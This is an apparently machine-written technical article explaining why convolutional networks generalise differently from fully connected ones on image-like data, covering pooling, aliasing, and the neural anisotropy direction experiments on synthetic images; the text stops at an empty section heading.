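# Convolutional and fully connected networks on image-like data: how architecture shapes generalisation

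## The networks compared and what inductive bias means

An image classifier is a function that takes the pixels of an image and returns a label, such as "cat" or "7". In supervised learning, a training procedure builds that function from correctly labelled examples. Most image classifiers today are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units connected by numerical weights that the training procedure adjusts. A designer chooses the network's architecture before training starts. The architecture specifies how many layers there are, which units feed into which, and which weights must be equal.

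In a fully connected network (also called a multilayer perceptron, or MLP), every unit in a layer takes input from every unit in the previous layer. A convolutional network (CNN) applies the same small filters at every position of the image. Given the same number of training photographs, the convolutional network usually labels new ones more accurately. Practitioners attribute this to its better "inductive bias".

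### Training error, test error and generalisation

Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, give the standard definitions. Images X and labels Y come from some fixed distribution D that nobody knows. The true risk of a classifier h is its chance of mislabelling a fresh example:

L_D(h) = P[h(X) ≠ Y]

The training error is the share of training examples that h mislabels. The test error is the same share on examples held back from training, and it estimates the true risk. The generalisation gap is the difference between the true risk and the training error. A good classifier needs low test error, which a small gap does not guarantee, since a classifier that guesses at random has almost no gap but is useless.

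A small experiment shows training error and held-out error diverging. Erkek, Balci and Halay (2026), in *Experimental Analysis of Neural Network-Based Image Classification on the CIFAR-10 Dataset*, trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes. Over ten passes through the training images, the training loss, a smooth stand-in for error that also penalises misplaced confidence, fell from 1.81 to 0.16. The loss on 5,000 held-out images reached its minimum of 0.77 in the fifth pass and then rose to 1.13. Accuracy on those images fell only from a peak of 74.8% to 73.6%, so most of the rise in loss came from overconfidence on images the network already got wrong.

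More training examples shrink the gap between training and test error. In *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*, LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998) gave the rule of thumb of the time, which puts the gap at roughly k(h/P)^α, where P is the number of training examples, h is the network's capacity (how flexibly it can fit data), k is a constant and α lies between 0.5 and 1. The rule predicts a large gap for very large networks. Modern networks have so much capacity that bounds of this kind become vacuous, yet they often fit their training images perfectly and still do well on new ones.

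### Why the data do not settle the answer

A grey image of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 1,024 numbers. A linear rule scores an image x by the weighted sum w·x. If the rule is trained on 100 such images, adding to w any vector u perpendicular to all 100 leaves every training score unchanged, and there are at least 924 independent directions for u. The score of a new image x changes by u·x, which is generally not zero. So if one set of weights fits the training data perfectly, infinitely many do, and they generally give new images different scores.

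*Exactness at Inference* (2026) makes the same point about neural networks with more weights than examples. All perfect fits match the data equally well, so which one training finds depends on the architecture and any symmetry it imposes, the optimiser, the scale of the initial weights and the stopping rule.

Inductive bias is whatever, besides the training data, makes a learner prefer one solution over others that fit the data equally well. Tom Mitchell introduced this sense of "bias" in a 1980 report, *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*. Bias in this sense is not a flaw, because a learner without it would have no basis for labelling anything new.

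A bias can work by restriction, which removes some solutions, or by preference, which ranks solutions without removing any. The linear rule shows how a preference can arise without being explicitly written into the training procedure. Suppose gradient descent, the standard training method, starts from w = 0 and fits the labels by least squares. Each step adds multiples of the training images to w, so w never gains a component perpendicular to all of them. Training therefore ends at the shortest weight vector that fits the labels perfectly.

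Researchers disagree about how much such preferences explain. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that a flexible set of solutions combined with a soft preference for simple ones accounts for much of the supposedly strange behaviour of deep networks. Sterkenburg and colleagues reply to such accounts that no theorem links the simplicity of an individual solution to its accuracy on new data, so the appeal to simplicity may rest on an undefended assumption about the world. Both views are compatible with a bias sometimes hurting performance. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) notes that the advantage of one architecture over another depends heavily on the data and the task.

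### One layer of each network

In the formulas, x(q) is the value of the image at pixel q, a(p) is the output of a layer at position p, and φ is a fixed nonlinear function such as the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The added constant b is also called a "bias", but it is unrelated to inductive bias.

Logistic regression is the simplest of the models and has no hidden layer:

P(y = 1) = σ( Σ_q w(q) x(q) + b ), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

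The linear classifier has one weight per pixel, and the boundary between its two classes is a plane in the space of images. Ye (2026), in *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning*, shows that the classifier's training loss is convex, so gradient descent cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. The deeper networks do not have this guarantee.

A fully connected layer computes many weighted sums of this kind and passes each through φ:

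a(p) = φ( Σ_q W(p, q) x(q) + b(p) ), the sum running over all pixels q

An MLP stacks several fully connected layers. The formula for each layer does not include distance, so the weight between an output and a neighbouring pixel plays the same role as the weight between that output and a pixel in the far corner.

A locally connected network (LCN) brings nearness in. Let N be the nine offsets that make up a 3 by 3 neighbourhood. Then

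a(p) = φ( Σ_(δ in N) w(p, δ) x(p + δ) + b(p) )

Each output now depends only on a small patch of the input, a property called locality. The weights still depend on p, so the filters in the top left corner and the centre can be quite different.

A convolutional layer drops that dependence:

a(p) = φ( Σ_(δ in N) w(δ) x(p + δ) + b )

A convolutional layer applies the same filter weights at every position, which is called weight sharing. This assumes that the same local pattern, such as an edge, is meaningful wherever it occurs in an image (*Data, Numbers, and Geometry*, 2026). The outputs of one filter form a grid called a feature map. In practice, a layer has many filters, each producing its own map.

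The savings can be counted for a 32 by 32 grey image and an output map of the same size, with a border of zeros around the image so that the filter fits at the edges. The count leaves out the constants b. Each of the 1,024 outputs of the fully connected layer needs 1,024 weights. The last column repeats the count for an image twice as wide and twice as high.

| Layer | Weights, 32 × 32 image | Weights, 64 × 64 image |
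|---|---:|---:|
| Fully connected | 1,048,576 | 16,777,216 |
| Locally connected, 3 × 3 | 9,216 | 36,864 |
| Convolution, one 3 × 3 filter | 9 | 9 |

On the smaller image, locality cuts the number of weights by a factor of about 114, and weight sharing cuts it by a further factor of 1,024. The difference is still large in realistic layers. Erkek and colleagues count 1,792 parameters, including constants, for 64 filters of 3 by 3 on a colour image, and more than 1.57 million for a fully connected layer of 512 units on the same image.

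Generalisation depends on which functions the weights can produce and which of those training reaches, not on the number of weights alone. Sterkenburg and colleagues recall the family of curves sin(αx), which has a single parameter and yet, with α large enough, can match any labelling of suitably placed points, however many there are.

### Pooling, equivariance and invariance

Convolutional networks usually shrink their feature maps on the way to the output, often by pooling, which summarises neighbouring values. In 2 by 2 max-pooling with a stride of 2, a window moves two pixels at a time and keeps the largest of the four values it covers, halving the map's height and width. Average pooling keeps the mean instead, and global average pooling reduces a whole feature map to its mean. LeCun and colleagues gave the reason for pooling: once a network has detected a stroke ending or a corner, the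 feature's exact position is useless for recognising a digit and potentially harmful, because it varies between writers.

Equivariance and invariance are often confused. Let g shift an image by some distance, and let f be a layer or a whole network. Then f is *equivariant* to translation if f(g(x)) = g(f(x)), meaning the output shifts along with the input. It is *invariant* if f(g(x)) = f(x), meaning the output stays the same. A convolution is equivariant, apart from effects at the borders. A classifier that should output "cat" wherever the cat appears in the image needs invariance. Even textbooks blur the terms. Ye, for example, uses "translation invariance" for the shifting of feature maps. *Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation* (2021) attributes an inflated view of what convolution guarantees partly to this confusion.

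Summing an equivariant map over all positions yields invariance, as *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) explains, while pooling over small windows yields it only approximately. *Generalization capabilities of translationally equivariant neural networks* (2021) separates pooling into a summarising step, which is equivariant, and a subsampling step, which preserves equivariance only for shifts that are multiples of the stride.

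Max-pooling with a window and stride of 2 can make the output depend on a pattern's position, even when a global average follows. For example, it turns the row 0 0 9 9 0 0 0 0 into 0 9 0 0, whose average is 2.25. Shifting the input one place to the right gives 0 0 0 9 9 0 0 0, which puts the two nines in different windows. The pooled row becomes 0 9 9 0 and the average doubles to 4.5. Shifting the input one more place returns the average to 2.25.

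In *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs*, Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026) traced such periodic sensitivity in trained networks to this mechanism. They found a larger cause of sensitivity to shifts in the fully connected layers at the end of many CNNs, which attach separate weights to each position. Adding global average pooling to VGG-16, an older network that ends in such layers, cut its average relative loss under shifts from 0.09 to 0.05.

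### LeNet and ResNet

LeNet-5, which LeCun and colleagues built to read handwritten characters, alternates convolution and pooling. Six 5 by 5 filters turn a 32 by 32 input image into six 28 by 28 maps, which average pooling reduces to 14 by 14. A second convolution produces sixteen 10 by 10 maps, which are pooled to 5 by 5. Layers of 120 and 84 units follow, then an output for each class. The network has 345,308 connections but only 60,000 free parameters because it shares weights.

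The two early convolutional layers of a LeNet hold 1,672 of those parameters. The layers of 120 and 84 units, which form an MLP on top of this small convolutional front end, hold 58,284, or 97%. The 120-unit layer is effectively fully connected because its 5 by 5 filters cover the whole of the 5 by 5 maps they take as input.

ResNet belongs to a later period, when designers wanted networks many times deeper. Depth had run into an obstacle that He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, called degradation: beyond some point, extra layers raised the error even on the *training* images, so overfitting could not be the cause. Their remedy was to add the input of a small block of layers back to its output:

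y = F(x) + x

A residual block outputs F(x) + x, where x is its input and F is typically two or three convolutional layers. If a block works best by leaving its input unchanged, training only has to push F towards zero. "Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition" compares networks with and without these residual connections on ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Without them, going from 18 to 34 layers raised the error on held-out images from 27.94% to 28.54%. With them, the error fell from 27.88% to 25.03%, and the connections added no parameters. The paper also describes a 152-layer network. Its ImageNet networks shrink the feature maps mostly through convolutions with a stride of 2, along with one early max-pooling layer, and end with global average pooling and a single fully connected layer.

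### What a fully connected network can imitate

A convolutional layer is a special case of a locally connected layer, which is itself a special case of a fully connected layer. Setting W(p, q) to zero wherever q lies outside the neighbourhood of p turns a fully connected layer into a locally connected one, and making the remaining weights equal across positions turns that into a convolution. An MLP can also reproduce pooling, since an average is a weighted sum and ReLU units can compute a maximum using max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a). A large enough MLP can therefore compute anything a CNN can.

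Li, Zhang and Arora (2020), in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, conclude that the difference in sample efficiency must come from the architecture together with the training algorithm. Lahoti, Karp and colleagues (2024), in *Role of Locality and Weight Sharing in Image-Based Tasks*, explain what this means for sample complexity, the number of training examples a learner needs to reach a given test error. An unconstrained algorithm could always build a CNN inside the MLP and do just as well, so any proof that MLPs need more examples has to specify how they are trained. Such proofs now exist for standard training methods.

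The degradation of deep networks is a similar example. A 34-layer plain network can reproduce an 18-layer one exactly by copying its layers and having the rest pass their input through unchanged, yet training failed to find a solution as good. The existence of good weights is therefore little evidence that gradient descent will find them.

LeCun and colleagues wrote in 1998 that a large enough MLP could in principle learn to cope with shifted characters. They added that this would take a very large number of examples, and that the network would probably end up with similar weight patterns repeated at many positions. This leaves open how many examples the MLP needs and why it fails with fewer.

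### Images with a planted signal

Photographs are poor material for answering this, because nobody can say exactly which feature of a photograph carries the label. Synthetic images remove the difficulty. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Anisotropy Directions*, generated images by the recipe

x = εyv + w

In the single-direction task, D(v), each image is x = εyv + w, where the label y is +1 or −1, v is a fixed pattern of unit length, ε is the size of the signal, and w is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every direction perpendicular to v. The noise has no component along v, so v·x equals εy exactly and its sign always gives the right label. If a network fits the training images but fails on new ones, ambiguous labels or a missing signal cannot be the reason. The experimenter can also change v and leave everything else alone, so a change in test accuracy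 reflects how well the pattern suits the network.

Lahoti and colleagues wanted a task closer to a photograph, in which an object can appear anywhere. They divide the image into k patches of d pixels, put a fixed pattern in one patch chosen at random, and add noise everywhere. The pattern has a plus or minus sign, which determines the label. They object that earlier theoretical work used tasks with no local pattern and no background, such as comparing the summed squares of two halves of a random input.

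Even the moving pattern leaves out much of what makes up real images. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are strongly correlated, while the noise in these images is independent, or nearly so, from pixel to pixel. A real cat varies in shape and lighting, may be partly hidden by furniture, and has several features that might each be enough to identify it. If an architecture does badly on D(v) for some v, that v may never occur in practice. Li and colleagues made one of their tests partly realistic by keeping the CIFAR-10 photographs but labelling each one by whether its first colour channel has a larger norm than its second.

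## A test with one informative direction: logistic regression against deep networks

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues reported in 2020 that logistic regression labels new images better than several well-known convolutional networks do on the single-direction task D(v). Most of these networks fitted their training images almost perfectly, but their accuracy on new images depended heavily on which pattern v carried the label.

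### What D(v) asks of a classifier

Every image x = εyv + w in D(v) has the value ε or −ε along v, depending on its label, and only Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in the other directions. The two classes therefore lie on parallel planes 2ε apart.

The main experiment used grey images of 32 by 32 pixels, with ε = 1 and σ = 3. Since v has unit length, a pattern spread evenly over the 1,024 pixels changes each of them by only 1/32, or about 0.03, while the noise in each pixel has a standard deviation of about 3, so the pattern would be invisible. It makes up about one part in 9,200 of the image's average squared length. The images also vary less along v (variance 1) than along any other direction (variance 9), so a method that looked for the directions of greatest variation would rank v last, even though v is the only informative direction and predicts the label without error.

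The noise can easily interfere with learning. Suppose a crude learner flips the sign of every training image labelled −1, averages all the images into a template t, and labels a new image x by the sign of t·x. The template contains εv plus leftover noise. In each of the other 1,023 directions, this noise has a standard deviation of σ/√n, which is 0.03 for n = 10,000 training images. Across all 1,023 directions, these small errors form a vector of length 0.96, almost as long as the signal, so the template labels only about 64% of new images correctly.

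Fitting the labels works much better than averaging. With 10,000 noisy images, any change to a linear rule's weights changes at least one training score, so w = v/ε is the only weight vector that reproduces every label exactly. Logistic regression has to match only the signs of the labels, which leaves it some freedom. But with this many images, any tilt away from the correct boundary brings some training images closer to the boundary and raises their loss.

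### Accuracy on Fourier patterns

No one can test every possible v. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues took their patterns from the two-dimensional Fourier basis, which describes the features of standard image collections well. Each pattern is a wave of light and dark stripes:

v(p₁, p₂) ∝ cos(2π(k₁p₁ + k₂p₂)/32)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the row and column of a pixel, and k₁ and k₂ are the numbers of waves that fit down and across the image. Larger values give finer stripes. The finest pattern, k₁ = k₂ = 16, is a checkerboard. A second run with sines instead of cosines gave similar results.

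Every pattern had its own data set of 10,000 training and 10,000 test images. The researchers trained each classifier for 20 passes through the training images by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights after each small batch of images. They used batches of 128 images and no explicit regularisation. The learning rate, which sets the size of the updates, fell linearly from a maximum of 0.5. Plotting the test accuracy for every pair (k₁, k₂) maps the frequencies on which a classifier succeeds.

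Logistic regression succeeded at every frequency. LeNet, VGG, ResNet-18 (an 18-layer ResNet) and DenseNet-121 each did well at some frequencies and badly at others, and these frequencies differed between architectures. Accuracy did not simply decline from broad bands to fine stripes. DenseNet-121, a 121-layer convolutional network in which layers also receive the outputs of earlier layers in the same block, generalised on only a few of the patterns despite its size.

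VGG, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 reached nearly 100% accuracy on their training images at all frequencies, so their errors on new images are failures to generalise. They must have fitted many of the training labels through accidental regularities in the noise. Earlier work had shown that deep networks can memorise a data set with no useful pattern in it, but these networks memorised even though a perfect predictor was available.

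LeNet's results are harder to interpret because its training accuracy did not reach 100% in every case. Some of its poor test results may come from a failure to fit the training images in 20 passes. LeNet also failed on a few patterns when the noise was removed, which supports this explanation. Without noise, every image is either εv or −εv, so the training and test sets contain the same two images, and a classifier that fits the training set also classifies the test set correctly.

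The task has a linear answer, and logistic regression considers only linear answers, so the maps don't show that it is the better image classifier. Surprisingly, the convolutional networks do much better with some patterns than with others, even though all the data sets are the same problem for a linear classifier, up to a rotation of the images.

### Ranking the directions for each network

The Fourier basis was a convenient choice, but the directions that suit a given network best need not be pure waves. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues therefore defined the neural anisotropy directions (NADs) of an architecture as a set of perpendicular unit vectors, one for each dimension of the image, ranked by how readily the architecture separates data along them. They estimated the NADs from the gradients of untrained networks.

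The researchers computed the ranking without using accuracies on D(v), then trained each network on D(v) with v set to one of its own NADs, again with ε = 1 and σ = 3. The experiment is a real test of whether accuracy declines along the ranking, since the decline would be guaranteed only if the ranking had come from those accuracies.

The accuracy of the convolutional networks fell steadily as the NAD index rose. It fell earliest and furthest in ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, which do best of the group on photographs such as those in ImageNet. These findings are compatible because a strong preference for certain directions helps when the useful features of photographs lie along them, and hurts when an experimenter makes the label depend on other directions.

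An MLP with three hidden layers of 500 units generalised perfectly along all of its NADs. It is nonlinear, has several layers and has about a million weights, roughly a hundred for each training image, so these properties are not enough to cause the convolutional networks' failures. LeNet did worse with only about 60,000 parameters.

The ranking means little for an MLP. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues proved that a ReLU network with one hidden layer has no preferred directions at the start of training. They conjectured that the slight preferences they measured in the deeper MLP came from estimating them with a finite number of random networks. If so, its NADs are close to an arbitrary set of perpendicular directions, and the perfect scores show that it handles them all equally well.

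### More examples, training speed and random patterns

A convolutional network might fail on a late NAD because it cannot represent the right rule, or because training finds another rule that fits the training data. To distinguish these explanations, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues varied the number of training images for two of the convolutional networks, keeping ε = 1 and σ = 3. Both needed fewer images when v was an early NAD. With enough images, ResNet-18 generalised perfectly whatever v's position in the network's NAD ranking. ResNet-18 can therefore represent the right rule, and its failures at 10,000 images come from training finding a different one.

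They attribute this to the network fitting the training data along early NADs before it uses later ones. If v is a late NAD, the network can first fit the training images using the many accidental correlations between the noise and the labels along earlier NADs. More examples weaken these accidental correlations and leave the real one intact. For the template learner, increasing the training set from 10,000 to 100,000 images reduces the length of the leftover noise from 0.96 to 0.30 and raises accuracy from 64% to 86%. These figures don't predict ResNet-18's performance, because a deep network does not learn by averaging, but it also benefits when accidental correlations weaken.

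Training speed also differs between directions. With the noise reduced to σ = 0.5, the convolutional networks still took much longer to reach a small training loss on some Fourier patterns than on others. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues also tracked the loss of LeNet and ResNet-18 along their NADs, at noise levels chosen to bring out the differences. Both networks ended with almost 100% test accuracy in every case, but they took much longer to train when v was a late NAD.

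The choice of directions also matters. When the researchers repeated the test on two convolutional networks at σ = 3 with a random set of perpendicular directions, each network reached about the same accuracy on most of the data sets, so a map made this way shows hardly any preference for particular directions.

The flat result follows from the geometry of high-dimensional space. A random unit vector in 1,024 dimensions has an average squared component of 1/1,024 along each NAD. Nearly every random pattern therefore mixes directions that suit the network with directions that don't, in similar proportions, which makes the scores similar too. Uniform scores across random patterns are not evidence that a network performs equally well on all patterns.

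### Later tests, including a vision transformer

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues did little tuning. They chose training settings that made the effect visible, kept them fixed, and based their conclusions on differences between patterns rather than on the accuracies themselves. Other settings could in principle have removed the differences.

Two papers from 2021 reran versions of the task with different settings. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2021), in *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?*, lowered the noise to σ = 1, trained for 100 passes instead of 20, and started from a learning rate of 0.05, a tenth of the earlier maximum. They also derived the NADs differently, from a model that approximates the network as a linear function of its weights near their starting values. The convolutional networks again did better on early NADs than on late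 ones.

The same paper also trained the approximate models on the task. The same directions were easy and hard for them as for the real networks, but the approximate models were much less accurate. The architecture and its initial weights therefore largely determine the order of difficulty, while the real networks gain a good deal of accuracy from changes during training that the approximation leaves out.

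In *A Neural Anisotropic View of Underspecification in Deep Learning*, Ortiz-Jimenez, Modas and colleagues (2021) used images with two channels. Each channel had its own informative direction, with a signal of 1 in the first and 0.5 in the second, and the noise was again σ = 1. Either channel alone determined the label. An MLP with two hidden layers scored 100% on new images for every pair of directions. ResNet-18 and LeNet did worse when both directions were late NADs.

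All the networks in the two-channel experiment reached a training loss close to zero, including LeNet, which trained for 50 passes. This partly settles the doubt about LeNet in the original maps, because LeNet can fit its training images and still generalise worse along late NADs. Incomplete training therefore does not explain all of its failures.

The original task is also narrow because one flat boundary separates the classes, no training label is wrong, and the images are synthetic. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues acknowledged that their results mostly concern separable data without label noise, and they suggested extending the method to transformers. Movahedi, Orvieto and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2024) addressed several of these points in *Geometric Inductive Biases of Deep Networks*.

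The first experiment used a curved boundary. The two classes formed concentric circles in a plane inside the space of images, and the other directions contained Gaussian noise. No straight line separates the circles, so logistic regression cannot solve this task. An MLP learned it whichever plane contained the circles, while ResNet-18 seldom generalised when the plane was chosen at random. ResNet-18 found the circular boundary when both axes of the plane were directions that suited it. When only one of them was, it did not use the information along the other and fitted the noise instead.

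Movahedi and colleagues then moved to photographs. They kept the CIFAR-10 images but replaced the labels with ones computed from a single direction u, using three rules of increasing complexity:

- linear: the sign of u·x + b
- quadratic: the sign of (u·x)² + b
- sinusoidal: the sign of sin(u·x) + b

The labels were computed from slightly noisy copies of the images, so some images near the boundary got the wrong label. The networks trained on the clean images until they fitted all the labels. Test accuracy fell for LeNet, ResNet-18 and a vision transformer as u moved to later directions, and it fell sooner under the more complex rules. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and combines information from all of them in each layer, so the directional effect is not limited to convolutional networks.

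With the photographs, however, the falling accuracy could be partly due to the data. Movahedi and colleagues ranked the directions by a combination of the network's preferences and the variation in the images themselves. Photographs vary far more along some directions than others, and a network may learn poorly from a direction in which the images hardly differ.

A synthetic version removes this possibility. Its images are x = εαu + w, where α is a Gaussian random number and the noise w is perpendicular to u. For the linear rule, Movahedi and colleagues set ε = 0.9 and σ = 1, so the images varied almost equally in all directions. The setting resembles D(v), except that the value along u can be anything, including very close to the boundary. The MLP did about equally well in all directions. LeNet, ResNet-18 and the vision transformer again did worse along the later ones, under all three rules.

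They also checked whether the effect depends on the learning rate or on having more parameters than training examples. ResNet-18 fitted every training label at learning rates of 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1. The smallest rate lowered its accuracy on new images, but early directions remained easier than late ones at every rate. They also trained a slightly smaller LeNet on 50,000 images, about as many as it had parameters, and its accuracy still depended on the direction. The advantage of early directions can therefore persist after a large increase in data, although it eventually disappeared for ResNet-18 on the easier task D(v), where no image lies close to the boundary.

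These reruns are not fully independent of the original work. Seyed-Mohsen Moosavi-Dezfooli is an author of all four papers, and Movahedi and colleagues built on the code from 2020. The effect has held up under different noise levels, training recipes and labelling rules, but mostly in studies by overlapping groups of researchers. The experiments are also small by current standards. Both the synthetic images and the CIFAR-10 photographs are 32 by 32 pixels, and Movahedi and colleagues make no claims about large data sets or foundation models, the large general-purpose networks trained on broad data.

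## How pooling makes convolutional networks favour some image frequencies

The convolutional networks tested on D(v) labelled new images well when the informative pattern had certain frequencies and badly when it had others. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues identified pooling as a major cause of this difference. Pooling can destroy the information in a pattern, or leave it intact but make it slower to learn.

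### Image frequency and aliasing

The brightness along a row of pixels can follow a wave cos(ωn), where n is the pixel's position and ω is the frequency. The wave repeats every 2π/ω pixels, or every 8 pixels when ω = π/4. At ω = 0 the row has uniform brightness, and at ω = π, the highest frequency a row can show, it alternates between light and dark at every pixel. The Fourier transform rewrites any row as a sum of these waves and their sine counterparts. Two-dimensional images can also be written as sums of waves, which look like stripes.

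Trouble starts when a layer shrinks the image. Here are two waves over eight pixels:

- ω = π/4: 1, 0.7, 0, −0.7, −1, −0.7, 0, 0.7
- ω = 3π/4: 1, −0.7, 0, 0.7, −1, 0.7, 0, −0.7

Keeping every second pixel turns both of them into 1, 0, −1, 0. This merging of different patterns is called aliasing, and it means that no later layer can recover from these four numbers which pattern the image contained.

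*Spatial Frequency Modulation for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) gives the highest frequency that sampling can preserve as the Nyquist frequency, which is half the sampling rate. A layer that halves the width keeps one sample for every two pixels, so its limit is a quarter of a cycle per pixel, or ω = π/2. Any wave above this limit appears in the output as a wave below it. *FVAR* (2025) shows that if X(ω) is the strength of each wave before shrinking, the output at frequency ω is ½[X(ω) + X(ω + π)]. In a real-valued image, a wave of frequency ω + π is the same as one of frequency π − ω, so the output combines each broad wave with one fine wave.

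### How much information pooling loses

Average pooling blurs the image with a filter, then keeps only some of the blurred pixels. The filter multiplies the amplitude of each wave in the image by a factor that depends on the wave's frequency ω. For the average of two neighbouring pixels, this factor is cos(ω/2), which falls from 1 for uniform brightness to 0 for the finest wave. *Fourier Neural Operators Explained* (2025) describes average pooling as a low-pass filter, which mostly lets low frequencies through. Max-pooling is not linear, so it has no such simple description. It emphasises local extremes and can distort larger patterns.

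Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues asked how well the best possible classifier could do on D(v) if it received only the output of a linear pooling layer. Let v be a wave of frequency ω, and let the layer keep one pixel in S. Their Theorem 1 gives

best accuracy = 1 − Q( εγ / (√2 σ) ), with γ² = S·|m(ω)|² / Σ |m(ω′)|²

Here Q(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z. The sum runs over the S − 1 other frequencies ω′ that aliasing places on top of ω. The quantity γ therefore compares how much of the informative wave passes through the filter with how much noise lands on the same spot. (The paper's appendix restates the theorem without the √2, but the proof that follows includes it.)

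The case of two-pixel averaging in one dimension can be checked by hand. Averaging multiplies the informative wave by cos(ω/2) and the waves of frequency π − ω, which carry only noise, by sin(ω/2). Subsampling then lays one of these noise waves exactly over the signal. The output contains a signal of ±ε cos(ω/2) in noise of standard deviation σ sin(ω/2), so the best accuracy is 1 − Q((ε/σ) cot(ω/2)). The theorem gives the same answer, with γ² = 2cot²(ω/2). For ε = σ = 1:

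| Frequency ω | Pixels per cycle | Signal after pooling | Noise after pooling | Best accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| π/4 | 8 | 0.92 | 0.38 | 99% |
| π/2 | 4 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 84% |
| 3π/4 | 2.7 | 0.38 | 0.92 | 66% |
| π | 2 | 0 | 1 | 50% |

The images in D(v) have no noise along v, so a classifier could label all of them correctly before pooling. But when v is a wave that alternates at every pixel, pooling averages it to zero, and the classifier can then do no better than chance.

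Pooling needs both averaging and subsampling to favour low frequencies, because subsampling makes fine and broad waves overlap, and averaging determines which of them dominates. Subsampling without averaging has m(ω) = 1 everywhere, and the formula then gives 84% at almost every frequency, so the loss is nearly the same for low and high frequencies. Averaging without subsampling weakens the fine waves but keeps them separate from the broad ones, so a later layer could amplify them again, except at ω = π.

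The standard remedy for aliasing is to blur a feature map before subsampling it, a technique network designers borrowed from signal processing (*Group Downsampling with Equivariant Anti-aliasing*, 2025). An ideal blurring filter passes every wave with a frequency below π/2 unchanged and blocks every wave above it. With this filter, the theorem gives perfect accuracy for all the low-frequency waves and 50% for all the high-frequency ones. Anti-aliasing therefore makes the preference for low frequencies more extreme.

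Recent designs differ in whether they discard high frequencies to avoid aliasing. *Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Artifact-free B-cos Networks* (2025) cuts them off explicitly, or blurs while downsampling, to keep aliasing artefacts out of its networks' explanations. *Spatial Frequency Modulation for Semantic Segmentation* instead shifts high frequencies to lower ones before downsampling, so that less of the signal lies above the limit. *FVAR*, a paper on image generation, treats the aliased part as useful evidence about edges and textures. The better choice presumably depends on how much of the useful information is fine detail.

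Theorem 1 describes pooling applied directly to the input, but real networks put convolutional layers first. Those layers can remove the interfering noise before pooling mixes it with the signal. A layer with several filters can also send several versions of the image through the same pooling step. For example, if one filter copied each pixel and another copied its right-hand neighbour, the two subsampled maps would together contain the whole row. Lost information is therefore unlikely to explain the failures of ResNet-18, which labelled new images perfectly along every NAD once it had enough training examples.

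### Slower learning along weakened frequencies

To study training separately from lost information, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues built a simple linear model of a network with pooling. It works directly on the list x of wave strengths in an image:

f(x) = θ · A(m ⊙ φ ⊙ x)

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The trainable numbers φ stand for a long stack of convolutional layers, which can strengthen or weaken each wave. The fixed numbers m are the pooling filter, A adds together the waves that aliasing merges, and θ is a fully connected output layer. The label appears only in entry ℓ of x, with strength ε, and noise of standard deviation σ affects all entries.

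In this model, pooling need not reduce accuracy. Setting φ to 1/m at ℓ and to zero everywhere else undoes the blurring and removes all the noise that would otherwise overlap with the signal. The best achievable accuracy is therefore the same for every ℓ where m is not zero, so any difference between these frequencies must come from training.

Lemma 1 describes the curvature of the loss, which measures how sharply its slope changes as a weight moves. With a squared loss and random Gaussian weights, the average matrix of curvatures with respect to φ is, up to a constant,

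ε² m²[ℓ] diag(e_ℓ) + σ² diag(m²)

The first term comes from the signal and affects only entry ℓ. The second comes from the noise and affects every entry in proportion to m². Gradient descent has to use steps small enough for the most sharply curved direction, or it overshoots and oscillates. Steps of that size make slow progress along weakly curved directions. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues therefore summarise the difficulty of a frequency by the ratio of the signal's curvature to the largest curvature of the noise:

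ζ(ℓ) = ε² m²[ℓ] / (σ² max m²)

If ζ is much larger than 1, training quickly moves towards the right solution. If it is around 1 or smaller, the noise determines how fast training proceeds.

For two-pixel averaging, the largest value of m² is 1, so ζ = (ε/σ)² cos²(ω/2). With ε = σ = 1, ζ is 0.85 at ω = π/4 and 0.15 at ω = 3π/4, so the finer wave has about a sixth of the curvature of the broader one. At the noise level of the main experiment, σ = 3, both values fall by a factor of nine. ζ is then well below 1 at every frequency, but it is still about six times larger at π/4 than at 3π/4.

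The lemma describes how fast a network learns along v, not how well it handles new images from D(v). Overfitting links the two, because a network that learns slowly along v fits the noise first. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues blamed this overfitting for the failures along late NADs, but the lemma does not prove that slow learning leads to it. The lemma also averages over random weights, so it describes the start of training better than the end, and it leaves out the nonlinear functions between the layers.

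### Removing the pooling layers

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues tested the effect of pooling directly by removing all pooling layers from their convolutional networks, resizing the fully connected layers to fit, and repeating the experiment on the Fourier patterns. Accuracy became much more even across frequencies.

The result also counts against the idea that the original networks failed because they were too flexible. The networks without pooling did better on new images even though they had more capacity to memorise noise. Without pooling, the feature maps stay large, so the fully connected layers need more weights. In LeNet-5, for example, removing both pooling steps would enlarge the maps that enter the 120-unit layer from 5 by 5 to 24 by 24, and increase that layer's weights from 48,000 to about 1.1 million.

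The experiment cannot show which aspect of pooling matters. It removes filtering and subsampling together, so it does not separate lost information from slow learning. Removing pooling also makes the fully connected part of each network much larger. Fully connected networks do about equally well in all directions, so some of the improvement may come from the networks having become more like MLPs. A cleaner test would change the pooling filter while keeping all layer sizes fixed.

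### Finding the preferred directions before training

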